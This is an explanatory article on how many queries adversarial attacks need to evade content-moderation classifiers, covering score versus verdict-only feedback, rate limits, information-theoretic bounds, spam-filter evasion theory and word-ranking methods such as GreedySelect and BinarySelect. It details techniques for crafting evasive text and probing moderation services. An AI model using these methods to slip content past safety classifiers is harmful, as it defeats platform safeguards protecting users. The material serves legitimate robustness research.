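# Query cost and rate limits in adversarial attacks on moderation services

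## What a moderation service reveals to someone testing it

Content moderation means checking what people post online against rules and acting on the posts that break them. Large platforms receive far more text than people could read, so software does the first check and often the only one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

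A moderation classifier is a model that labels a text according to whether it breaks a content rule. Some platforms build their own. Others use a hosted moderation service, which runs the classifier on the provider's servers and receives requests from customers' programs through an API (application programming interface). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such service, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

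Classifiers miss some violations by accident, but people can also cause a miss on purpose by rewording a text so that the classifier no longer flags it but human readers still understand it the same way. Research papers call such an evasive text an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The idea comes largely from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. In text, even the smallest change replaces a whole word or character, and the sentence must still mean the same thing.

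Someone who cannot look inside the classifier has to use trial and error to find a version of their content that gets past it. How hard that is depends on what the service returns after each attempt, which in turn depends on how the service reaches its decision.

### From text to score to verdict

Inside a classifier the first result is a number, and the yes or no comes later. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, give the arithmetic for a system that Pinterest runs to find low-quality posts. The model takes in an image with its accompanying text and computes one number for the answer "yes" (this post belongs to the low-quality class) and another for "no". With *y* and *n* for the two numbers, the score is

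score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Equal numbers give 0.5. A "yes" that leads by 2.3 gives 0.91.

Suppose a forum for crime novels bans comments that give away an ending. Its classifier scores each comment for how likely it is to do so, and the forum removes anything that scores at or above a threshold of 0.70. A member submits "The gardener did it." The score is 0.91, and the verdict is "flagged". "The gardener was behind it" scores 0.85 and is still flagged. "It all comes back to the gardener" is an evasive text because it scores 0.62 and stays up, although any reader of crime novels would understand it.

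The site's operator chooses the threshold, so it need not be 0.70. A higher threshold catches fewer innocent posts but lets more violations through. Coral, which is comment software for news sites and can use Perspective's scores, came with a default of 0.8 that each site could change. Pinterest chooses its threshold based on the share of bad posts it is willing to miss.

Many services compute several scores at once. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service, lists thirteen categories, including harassment, hate and violence. The service returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each category, plus one overall flag. In the guide's sample response, for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not. The guide gives no thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,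 a user reports that the service flagged an image for violence at only 0.35. If both results came from the same version of the model, the threshold is 0.35 or lower for violence and above 0.37 for graphic violence, so a tester who assumed a cut-off of 0.5 for both would be wrong about at least one.

### Human review and penalties

A flag does not always lead to removal. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022).

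Hartmann and colleagues describe three ways to combine scores with people. Moderators can review the posts themselves with the score as a guide, or review only posts near the threshold. A site with little money can instead let the threshold decide everything, though Jigsaw advises against this. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises the second approach with two thresholds. Software accepts posts that score below the lower threshold and rejects those above the upper one, and people judge the rest. At Pinterest, simpler models settle the easy cases first. The scoring model then handles the rest, passing low scores automatically but sending all high scores to reviewers. It passes about 42% of these posts, and Pinterest still samples some of them for audit.

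Reviewers matter to an evader because they read for meaning. A rewording that lowers a score does little against a person who understands the sentence, so when a post falls in the review band, its score does not predict the reviewer's decision. Human review is becoming rarer at Meta, the largest company in the field. Citing Axios, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of the company's content review. In Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, staff said that by November some of the remaining teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half their former size, and complained that the AI systems handle nuance badly. Meta answered that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Even if those figures hold for ordinary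 posts, they are averages and don't show how well the systems handle text that someone has reworded to get past them.

The consequences of a final verdict also vary. A platform can delete the post, put it behind an age barrier, block it in some countries, attach a warning or stop recommending it. It can also penalise the account, usually by recording a strike, which brings the account closer to a restriction or ban. At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

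### Queries and what they return

A query is one text submitted to the classifier, whether through an API or as a post. Submitting "The gardener did it" and two rewordings of it takes three queries. The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed for one evasive text. Researchers set a budget to compare methods fairly by their attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts for which the search finds a version that changes the verdict. A success rate means little without its budget, since a method that succeeds on 90% of texts with 5,000 queries each may be useless to someone limited to 50.

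NIST divides attacks that work only through queries into two classes, based on what the attacker gets back. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's numerical confidence after every query. In a decision-based attack, which papers on text usually call a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the verdict.

If the service returned scores, the crime forum member would see 0.91, then 0.85, then 0.62. The second wording failed, but the drop to 0.85 suggests that the change helped. If the service returned only verdicts, the same three queries would give "flagged", "flagged" and "not flagged", and after the second one the member couldn't tell whether the new wording had moved closer to the threshold or further from it. NIST names the number of queries as the main difficulty for both classes of attack and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Most of the methods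 it lists were developed on images, so the figure is only a rough guide for text.

### Three places to test a text

An attacker can send the gardener sentence to three kinds of place. The table gives invented results for each.

| Where the sentence goes | What comes back | What the test uses up |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted API | Spoiler score 0.91, flagged: true | One request from the API's allowance |
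| The forum's posting box | The comment disappears, or it stays up | One post, and perhaps a mark against the account |
| A surrogate classifier on the attacker's own machine | Spoiler score 0.78, and every number inside the model | Computing time only |

The APIs of all five commercial moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues audited return confidence scores, which are enough for a score-based attack. Providers have a good reason to return them, because customers need the scores to set their own thresholds. Access is also often cheap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes its moderation model as free to use within a rate limit, which caps the number of requests over a given time.

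A member who can only post comments learns much less. At most they see whether a comment stayed up, which is a poor indicator of the classifier's verdict. The clearest measurements come from Bluesky, a social network that, unlike most platforms, publishes its moderation decisions as a public stream. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, studied 10.6 million labels that the network's default moderation service put on posts in 2025. Half of the "porn" labels arrived within 7.1 seconds of the post. For "rude", a label applied mostly to replies and often to plain text, the median delay was 8.4 days, which the researchers interpret as a sign of human involvement. A tester who finds a rude reply still up after an hour has therefore learned almost nothing about the service's verdict.

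Waiting longer does not solve the problem. Singh and colleagues also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled. Its recall, the share of harmful posts that it catches, was only 0.222. So when a reworded post survives on Bluesky, the rewording may have worked, or the original might have survived too. An attacker could try to find out which by also posting the original, but that requires another post that deliberately breaks the rules.

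Some comment forms reveal the classifier's decision before a comment is published. In an older version of Coral, a commenter whose text scored above the site's threshold got a warning and a chance to edit it before it appeared. If the edited version still scored too high, it went to a moderator. The warning is meant to make people cool off, and it probably helps with that. The commenter can also use it to learn whether a text exceeds the site's actual threshold on the classifier it actually uses, before anything is public.

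A surrogate classifier is a model that the attacker runs privately in place of the real one. Many hate-speech and toxicity models are free to download, and anyone who downloads one can inspect its parameters as well as its scores. The platform's rate limits and account rules don't apply to these tests, because no query reaches the platform. However, a text that evades the surrogate may not evade the platform's own classifier.

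### When a test predicts the platform's verdict

Results from testing a hosted API also carry over to a platform only if the platform uses the same model with the same threshold. If a second crime forum rents the same classifier as the first but removes everything above 0.50, "It all comes back to the gardener" still scores 0.62, so the second forum removes it even though the first leaves it up.

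Differences between models are large. Hartmann and colleagues sent the same collections of hateful and harmless texts to all five services. On ToxiGen, a collection that expresses hate mostly by implication, OpenAI's service missed 33% of the hateful texts and Perspective missed 75%. Part of that gap may come from the services' thresholds rather than from what the models can recognise. The researchers also measured the chance that each service scores a hateful text higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and the two were close, at 87% for OpenAI and 83% for Perspective. A stricter threshold would have let Perspective catch many more of the hateful texts, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

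In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general chatbots used as moderators. They found that the outcome for identical content depends largely on which system judges it. The systems agreed more on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education or class, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. A tester therefore cannot assume that two systems differ by a constant amount across subjects.

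A match also does not last. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Platforms change their thresholds too. In early 2025, to reduce mistakes, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases added more layers of review before removing content. Meta announced the change without giving figures. An outsider whose test post stayed up that spring could not have known whether the wording or the threshold was responsible.

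### What a search costs

The system whose verdict counts therefore gives the attacker little information compared with systems whose verdicts don't count. Whichever system the attacker chooses, a search uses three kinds of resources.

The number of queries is the basic measure of what an attack requires. It depends on the length of the text, the search method and whether the service returns scores.

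How long an attack takes depends on the number of queries it needs and how fast the service accepts them. Rate limits slow honest researchers too. One part of the audit by Hartmann and colleagues took two weeks of continuous requests because some of the services accepted only one query per second. On a platform, the rate depends on the posting cap (how much one account may post in a given time) and on how long each answer takes to arrive.

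Finally, an attacker can lose accounts through flagged queries, those that the classifier marks as violating. A search for an evasive text starts from a text that the classifier already flags and usually produces many more flagged versions before it finds one that passes. An API built for testing text simply returns these results, but in a posting box each flagged query may count against the account, so the attacker can run out of accounts long before running out of time.

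## The size of the search and the information in each answer

The member of the crime forum needed three attempts to find a text that evaded moderation. Most searches need far more, because a comment can be reworded in an enormous number of ways and each verdict rules out very few of them.

### Counting the rewordings

Research on text attacks concentrates on word substitution, in which the attacker swaps some of a sentence's words for others with a similar meaning. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes an attacker who either keeps each word or replaces it with one from a list of substitutes, trying to change the classifier's output with as few queries as possible.

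Suppose a text has *n* words, the attacker changes *k* of them, and each word has *s* possible substitutes. The number of candidate texts is

C(n,k) × s^k

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *n*. For a comment of 43 words with three changes and ten substitutes per word, C(43,3) is 43 × 42 × 41 / 6 = 12,341. Multiplying by 10³ gives about 12.3 million candidates. At one query per second, testing them all would take 143 days.

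The number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of words changed. One change gives 430 candidates, two give 90,300 and four give 1.2 billion. *Expanding Scope* (2023) points out that the total is (s+1)^n − 1 if the attacker may change any number of words. For this comment, that is about 6 × 10^44, which is too many to test. Attackers therefore use heuristics, which often find a text that works but aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

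The attacker can discard many candidates without a query because their substitutes don't fit the sentence. If only two of the ten substitutes for each word fit, the 12.3 million candidates shrink to 98,728. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) treats this reduction as a separate step before the search.

### The information in a verdict

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *Information theory and coding* (Sutera, 2019) illustrates this with a guessing game from a textbook by David MacKay, in which a player has to identify a number from 0 to 63. Six yes-or-no questions are enough if each one splits the remaining numbers in half, because 2^6 = 64. By the same arithmetic, 24 perfectly chosen questions could single out one text among 12.3 million.

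In the second game, a submarine is in one of 64 squares, and the player can name only one square at a time. A miss on the first guess leaves 63 squares, so it gives only log₂(64/63), or about 0.02 bits. Submitting rewordings one by one is much closer to this game, because no single comment can test whether the evasive text is in the first half of the attacker's list.

How much a verdict is worth on average depends on the share of queries that pass, *q*:

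information per verdict = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q)

The average information per query is highest, at one bit, when half the queries pass. When 5% pass, each pass gives 4.3 bits but each "flagged" answer gives 0.07, for an average of about 0.29 bits.

Suppose that only one of the 12.3 million candidates evades the classifier. Identifying it takes log₂(12,341,000), or 23.6 bits. Suppose also that the attacker can submit texts that would be useless as posts, such as the comment with half its words missing, and that 5% of all queries pass. Each answer then gives at most 0.29 bits on average, so the attacker needs at least 23.6 / 0.29, or about 82 queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives the general rule that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each answer.

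The figure of 82 assumes that every candidate is equally likely at the start, that no query has more than a 5% chance of passing, and that the attacker learns only from the verdicts. An attacker who already suspects which words matter may need fewer queries, while one who gets unreliable answers will need more. Even under these assumptions, 82 is a minimum that may be impossible to reach, because each query would have to divide the remaining candidates in the right proportion, and usually no text does that.

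Scores can carry much more information. A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, which would reduce the minimum to four queries. But similar texts tend to get similar scores, so most of each score is predictable and the real gain is smaller.

### Guessing blindly

Often any text that evades the classifier will serve the attacker's purpose. If a fraction *p* of the candidates evade it and the attacker picks at random, the search takes 1/*p* tries on average. That is 20 tries when *p* is 5% and 1,000 when it is 0.1%. The number of tries varies widely from one search to another. When *p* is 5%, the first 20 tries all fail in 36% of searches, and the attacker needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of success.

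Blind guessing with a 5% success rate needs fewer queries than the minimum of 82 because it is an easier task, in which about 617,000 of the 12.3 million candidates would count as a success. If only one did, trying them in random order would take 6.2 million queries on average.

Real searches for a rare evasive text usually need fewer queries than guessing but well over the minimum. They beat guessing when a result for one candidate also applies to others. In the 43-word comment, any given substitution appears in 86,100 of the three-change candidates, so if replacing "gardener" lowers the score once, it will probably help in many of them. Searches exceed the minimum because the attacker could have predicted the results of many queries.

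A search can also take more than 1/p queries. Some methods first test how much each word matters, which for this comment uses 43 queries before the first substitution. If one candidate in 20 works, trying candidates without this test would take only about 20 queries on average. The 1/p rule also assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success, but a search that changes one word at a time may stay among similar candidates that all fail.

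Averaging the evasion rate over many texts can also underestimate the number of tries needed. Suppose 10% of candidates evade for half of an attacker's texts, and only 0.1% for the other half. The average rate is about 5%, which implies about 20 tries per text. But the easy texts take an average of 10 tries and the hard ones 1,000, so the true mean is 505. For some texts, no candidate on the list evades, so the search never succeeds.

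### Spam filters and linear classifiers

The theory of evasion by queries began with research on spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a message that passes the filter with nearly the fewest possible changes. They studied linear classifiers, which give every feature of a message a fixed weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

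The number of queries an attacker needs to learn the weights depends on whether features can vary by degrees. If they can, the attacker can increase one feature until the verdict flips, then locate the flipping point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Doing this for every feature reveals the weights to any desired accuracy, and the number of queries grows only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of features.

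A word, however, is either in a message or not, so there is no range of values to halve. For such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also proved that, if every change counts equally, an attacker can find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes without knowing which words can affect the verdict. Starting from a message that passes, the attacker keeps undoing changes, or replacing two with one, as long as the message still passes. This again takes a polynomial number of queries.

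A search that takes a polynomial number of queries can still require more than 100,000 emails. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran their method 1,000 times in each setting. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Lists of 1,000 words cut the medians to between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude runs that never found a usable starting point, which were 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer with knowledge of the field could use far fewer queries.

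An attacker can save queries by reusing what earlier ones revealed. In a linear filter, a word has the same weight in every message, so a spammer who finds "good words", which the filter associates with legitimate email, can add them to any number of messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many queries it took to find those words.

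| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| From public word lists, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words that testing finds | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The tests in the last two rows start from a message that the filter only just blocks, so adding a single good word changes the verdict. If the message were far above the threshold, the filter would block it whichever word the spammer added, and the verdict would give almost no information about that word.

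Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on how often the spammer can use the result. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The list of good words also goes out of date. Adding good words to spam reduced the amount the original filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%, but after retraining on examples of the attack, the filters blocked practically as much spam as they had before the attack.

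### Convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to a larger family of classifiers. Each message can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, which a classifier divides into a flagged region and an unflagged one. The classifier is convex-inducing if at least one of these regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so is a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere and flags the rest.

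If the flagged region is convex, an attacker can rule out many rewordings with a few queries. Suppose the attacker measures the size of a rewording by adding up the changes to all features. To test whether any change of a given size can succeed, the attacker changes one feature at a time by that full amount, once upwards and once downwards. With *D* features, this takes at most 2*D* queries. If the classifier flags all of them, it must also flag every mixture of them, so the attacker needs a larger change. If one passes, a smaller change may be enough. The attacker can then find the approximate size of the smallest successful change by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes.

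If a classifier uses 100 features and the smallest change that evades it is known to measure between 1 and 1,000 units, an attacker can find a change within 10% of the smallest in seven rounds of halving. This takes at most 1,400 queries and doesn't require working out the full shape of the classifier's boundary. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100 queries.

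But the guarantee depends on how the attacker measures cost and which region is convex. If cost is straight-line distance, the same formulas give a worst case of more than 10^37 queries for 100 features and 10% accuracy. If the unflagged region is the convex one, the method for summed changes needs a number of queries that grows roughly with the fifth power of *D*.

### Why neural text classifiers are different

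Both lines of work assume that the classifier stays fixed during the search and always gives the same verdict for the same input. They also assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker may get noisy answers, may know only some of the features and can submit only real objects such as emails. Turning a desired combination of features into a real email is generally difficult.

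Neural text classifiers cause further problems for the theory. They have no fixed weight per word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Gardener" may raise the spoiler score in "The gardener did it" and hardly matter in "The gardener finds the body in chapter one". A substitution that works in one comment may therefore fail in the next, and the attacker may have to repeat much of the search for each text. There is also no reason to expect either region to be convex. Two flagged comments can have an unflagged one between them, so the attacker can no longer use a few verdicts to infer the verdict for everything in between.

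The worst-case guarantees therefore don't apply to neural classifiers, although this doesn't make these classifiers hard to evade in practice. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) later looked beyond these two families in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asking how many queries an attacker needs to perform about as well as one who knows the whole model. Their bounds suggest that some training methods force attackers to use more queries than others do.

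### Halving the distance in images and in text

Attackers can use binary search against image classifiers because pixel values are numbers. Given an original image and another that already gets the desired verdict, an attacker can blend the two in any proportion, and every blend is a valid image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses such blends to find the decision boundary, where the verdict changes. Each query halves the range of possible proportions, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

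At the boundary, the attack submits many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. About half fall on each side, so each verdict gives nearly one bit of information. Averaging the noise patterns according to their verdicts estimates the direction that leads deeper into the desired region. The attack takes a step in that direction, blends the result with the original image again and repeats, getting closer to the original each time. Chen and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that the classifier's output changes smoothly and does not level off at the boundary.

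An attacker cannot submit a blend of "gardener" and "landscaper", but can build a path by starting from a very different comment that stays up and restoring the original words one at a time. The verdict must flip at some point on the path, and if the two comments differ in 16 words, binary search finds a flip in four queries. But restoring the words in another order may change where the verdict flips, many of the texts along the path are ungrammatical, and the text where the verdict flips may no longer mean what the original did.

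The attacker also can't take small random steps, because replacing a single word can move the score well past the threshold. An attacker who sees only verdicts on text has to approximate the image method, for example by representing words as lists of numbers, changing those numbers slightly and then choosing the real word nearest to the result. That word can put the text back on the flagged side, and the attacker needs another query to find out whether it has.

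## Finding the words that matter most

An attacker who replaces words at random wastes most queries on words that hardly affect the verdict. If the crime forum's classifier reacts to "gardener", replacing "yesterday" won't help. Most score-based attacks on text therefore rank the words by how much they affect the score, then replace them in that order until the verdict changes. Both steps use queries, and on long texts ranking the words can take as many queries as replacing them.

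### Removing one word at a time

Word-importance ranking usually works by leaving out a word and recording how far the score falls. If f(X) is the score of the whole text X, then

importance of a word = f(X) − f(X without the word)

The attacker computes this for every word and sorts the results. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) uses the same definition and notes that a text of *n* words needs *n* runs of the model, each with a different word missing. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) calls this procedure GreedySelect. Some attacks replace the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, which takes the same number of queries.

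Suppose a forum member wants to post "Finished it yesterday and the gardener did it". The moderation service gives the post a score of 0.91, above the forum's threshold of 0.70. The scores in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| gardener | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| did | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Finished | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| any of the other five | 0.90 | 0.01 |

After eight queries, the member knows to replace "gardener" first but has no evasive text yet, because all eight shortened comments still score above the threshold. The member then tries substitutes for "gardener", at one query each, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the classifier still flags the comment, the member does the same with "did".

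Comparing the length of the texts with the total number of queries shows how much of an attack's query count comes from ranking. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) ran an attack with GreedySelect on four collections of texts. The totals below are averages for successful attacks on DistilBERT, a compact neural language model used as the classifier.

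| Texts | Average length in words (queries for ranking) | Queries in all | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 215 | 425 | 51% |
| Reviews of businesses | 157 | 329 | 48% |
| News items | 43 | 153 | 28% |
| Short film reviews | 20 | 50 | 40% |

The shares are approximate, since the texts on which the attack succeeded may be shorter or longer than average. They also depend on how thoroughly an attack searches for substitutes. On the same film reviews, the CLARE attack used 29,460 queries, and a single ranking pass over 215 words would be less than 1% of that. CLARE changed only 1% of the words, compared with 7% for the GreedySelect attack. An attacker who wants a very light rewording therefore uses most queries to find replacements, and reducing the number of ranking queries helps mainly those who accept a heavier rewording.

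Ranking does not always reduce the total number of queries. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, compared their own ranking with a random order on film reviews. Ranking took 563 queries rather than 508, but it raised the success rate from 90.5% to 96.4% and reduced the share of words changed from 13.3% to 7.5%. The main benefit was changing fewer words, which matters because people still have to understand the text in the same way. With a cap of 50 queries, GreedySelect could not finish ranking a 215-word review, so random order becomes a serious alternative.

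The drop in score is also an imperfect measure of importance. As Maheshwary and colleagues note, removing a word changes the meaning of the sentence, so it is unclear whether the score fell because the word was gone or because the sentence no longer made sense. The measure can also underrate repeated words. If a comment names the gardener twice, removing either mention may barely lower the score, and GreedySelect would then rank both near the bottom.

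### Removing half the text

BinarySelect, the method that Ghosh and Rusert propose, removes large pieces first. For the forum comment, the attacker submits one version without "Finished it yesterday and" and another without "the gardener did it". Suppose these score 0.90 and 0.08. The second half matters more, so the attacker divides it and submits the full comment without "the gardener" (0.73) and then without "did it" (0.78). Finally, the attacker removes "the" (0.90) and "gardener" (0.74) separately. This finds "gardener" in six queries instead of eight.

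Each division halves the text being searched and uses two queries, so finding the first word in a text of n words takes about 2 log₂(n) queries. That is 6 queries for eight words and between 15 and 16 for 215 words. The advantage over GreedySelect therefore grows quickly with length.

To find the next word, the attacker reuses the scores already collected. Among the pieces not yet divided, "did it" caused the largest drop, so two more queries are enough to find "did". By then the attacker has used eight queries, as many as GreedySelect needs to rank the whole comment.

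Ghosh and Rusert tested both methods on 1,000 film reviews and 1,000 news items. On the film reviews, BinarySelect needed an average of 17.2 queries to find the first word and 57.0 to find the first ten, while GreedySelect needed 230.6 regardless of how many words the attacker wanted. On the news items, BinarySelect needed 12.5 queries for the first word and 35.9 for ten, only slightly fewer than GreedySelect's 39.5. Most comments on a platform are closer in length to the news items.

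The two methods often choose different words. In 583 of the 1,000 film reviews, GreedySelect's top word was not among BinarySelect's top ten. In the other 417, its median position was second, so BinarySelect put it first in at most about 210 reviews. BinarySelect's top ten still did better than ten words picked at random, which missed GreedySelect's top word in 921 reviews. On news items, BinarySelect's top ten missed it in 255 cases.

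BinarySelect can disagree with GreedySelect without being the worse method. When a comment names the gardener twice in the same half, removing that half can reveal that the classifier depends on those mentions, which GreedySelect would overlook. But BinarySelect can also discard an important word early because the other words in that half matter little. Only a full attack can show which ranking is more useful.

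### When a cheaper ranking makes the attack dearer

Ghosh and Rusert ran such attacks with different limits on how many words the attacker could change. The table shows their results for attacks on film reviews against a classifier built on ALBERT, another compact language model. The last column is the average number of queries per text divided by the success rate, which gives the average number of queries needed to produce one evasive text, including queries from failed searches.

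| Most words the attack may change | GreedySelect: queries per text (success) | BinarySelect: queries per text (success) | Queries per evasive text, GreedySelect / BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 267 (25%) | 81 (13%) | 1,087 / 633 |
| 15 | 318 (47%) | 172 (32%) | 677 / 546 |
| 30 | 369 (65%) | 266 (47%) | 568 / 561 |
| 50 | 417 (75%) | 356 (61%) | 556 / 580 |
| No limit | 571 (95%) | 709 (95%) | 600 / 745 |

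With a limit of five words, BinarySelect cuts the queries per text by 70% but succeeds only about half as often, so it uses 42% fewer queries per evasive text. With a limit of 30 words, the two methods use almost the same number of queries, and with no limit BinarySelect uses 24% more.

One reason is that the two methods use their queries at different times. GreedySelect uses *n* queries at the start and none afterwards. BinarySelect uses more queries for each word it finds, and to rank every word it must test all the larger pieces as well as the single words. That takes 14 queries for the eight-word comment and nearly 2*n* for long texts. A search that fails usually works through much of the text first, so it uses most of these queries.

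The other reason is that a poorly chosen word adds queries in the replacement step. BinarySelect saves about 198 queries when finding the first word in a 215-word review. If each word has ten substitutes to test, 20 poorly chosen words add 200 queries and cancel that saving. The follow-up by Belde and colleagues gives some evidence that this happens. In their attacks on film reviews, attacks with BinarySelect changed 9% of the words, or about 19 in a review of average length, while those with GreedySelect changed 7%, or about 15. With no limit on changes, successful attacks took 484 queries with BinarySelect and 425 with GreedySelect.

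An attacker who knew in advance how many words they would have to change in a text could pick the method that needed fewer queries. Ghosh and Rusert simulated this for attacks on DistilBERT with no limit on changes. Using BinarySelect for texts that needed at most 30 changes and GreedySelect for the rest took 341 queries per text, against 407 for GreedySelect alone and 526 for BinarySelect alone. In practice the attacker doesn't know the number of changes, so Ghosh and Rusert tried to predict it from the classifier's confidence on the original text. The best version took 419 queries per text, slightly more than GreedySelect alone.

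Belde and colleagues introduced Hybrid Select, which instead combines the methods within each text. The attacker narrows the search by removing large pieces, then switches to single words once a piece is no longer than a set share of the text, usually 10%. In the sentence-level version, the attacker removes each sentence in turn to find the most influential one, then divides that sentence further, so the remaining sentences stay whole during the first round.

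On film reviews with DistilBERT, a sentence-level hybrid took 362 queries, 15% fewer than GreedySelect. It succeeded on 98% of the texts and changed 9% of the words, compared with 99% and 7% for GreedySelect. Belde and colleagues report a reduction of about 25%, measured against BinarySelect, which used more queries than GreedySelect.

The saving is also less dependable on other texts and classifiers. On news items, the sentence-level hybrid used 160 to 172 queries, more than GreedySelect's 153, though a hybrid without the sentence step used only 138. On business reviews with a stronger model, DeBERTa, the sentence-level hybrid used 403 to 639 queries, depending on whether each division produced two, three or six pieces, while GreedySelect used 462. The wrong setting can therefore add more queries than the right one would have saved, and an attacker also has to use queries to find the right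 one.

### Earlier ways to save queries

Before BinarySelect, researchers had already reduced queries by getting some of the information about which words matter from another source. Maheshwary and colleagues (2021) describe a method in which the attacker trains a separate model that gives each word an attention weight, which measures how much the model relies on that word. The attacker runs this model privately and so gets the weights without querying the target. In their tests, the model used to attack a film-review classifier was trained on business reviews.

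The attention weights show which words matter but not which ones have effective substitutes. To estimate that, the attacker uses locality-sensitive hashing to turn each possible rewording into a short code, which tends to be the same for similar texts. The attacker then submits one rewording from each group with the same code, assuming the others would score about the same. Finally, the attacker ranks each word by its attention weight multiplied by the largest drop in score among its samples.

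On film reviews with a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, this reduced the number of queries from 1,584 to 563 compared with an older attack called PWWS, while the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. The saving was smaller compared with TextFooler, which ranks words by deletion and already used fewer queries. The number fell from 1,130 to 750 in that case.

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the queries needed to replace words and leaves the ranking step unchanged. The attacker keeps a table of how much each substitution lowered the score in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, the attacker uses a statistical test to pick out the substitutes with a record of large drops, and submits only those. On film reviews with BERT, this took 502 queries, compared with 694 for TextFooler. The average saving across all experiments was 32.6%.

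BufferSearch shows that past results are useful on average, even though a word's effect depends on its context. But an attacker with only one text has no past results to use and saves no queries. BufferSearch still deletes every word once to rank the words, so ranking takes up a larger share of the remaining queries. For a 215-word review, that share rises from about 31% to 43%.

### When only the verdict comes back

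All of these ranking methods rely on small changes in the score. If the forum returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", all eight shortened versions of the gardener comment come back "flagged", because even the lowest score, 0.74, is above the threshold. The member has used eight queries and still can't tell whether "gardener" matters more than "yesterday".

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *LimeAttack* that deleting words is useless for ranking them in hard-label attacks, because removing one word hardly ever changes the verdict. Research on explaining classifiers supports this. A common test there removes words in order of supposed importance until the decision flips. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two versions, one that counts how often removing the top word alone is enough and another that measures what share of the text must be removed.

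*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports that many models' decisions didn't change until a very large part of the input was removed. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), changing the decision on long medical texts required removing an average of 44 tokens (words or parts of words) in one setup and 220 in another. Both studies removed words in an order based partly on attention weights, and a better order might have needed fewer removals. The gap between 44 and 220 shows how much the order matters, but even the lower average is far more than one token.

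The formula for the information in a verdict leads to the same conclusion. If one deletion in a hundred changes the verdict, the attacker learns only 0.08 bits per query on average. Removing more words at a time changes the verdict more often, so the attacker learns more from each query.

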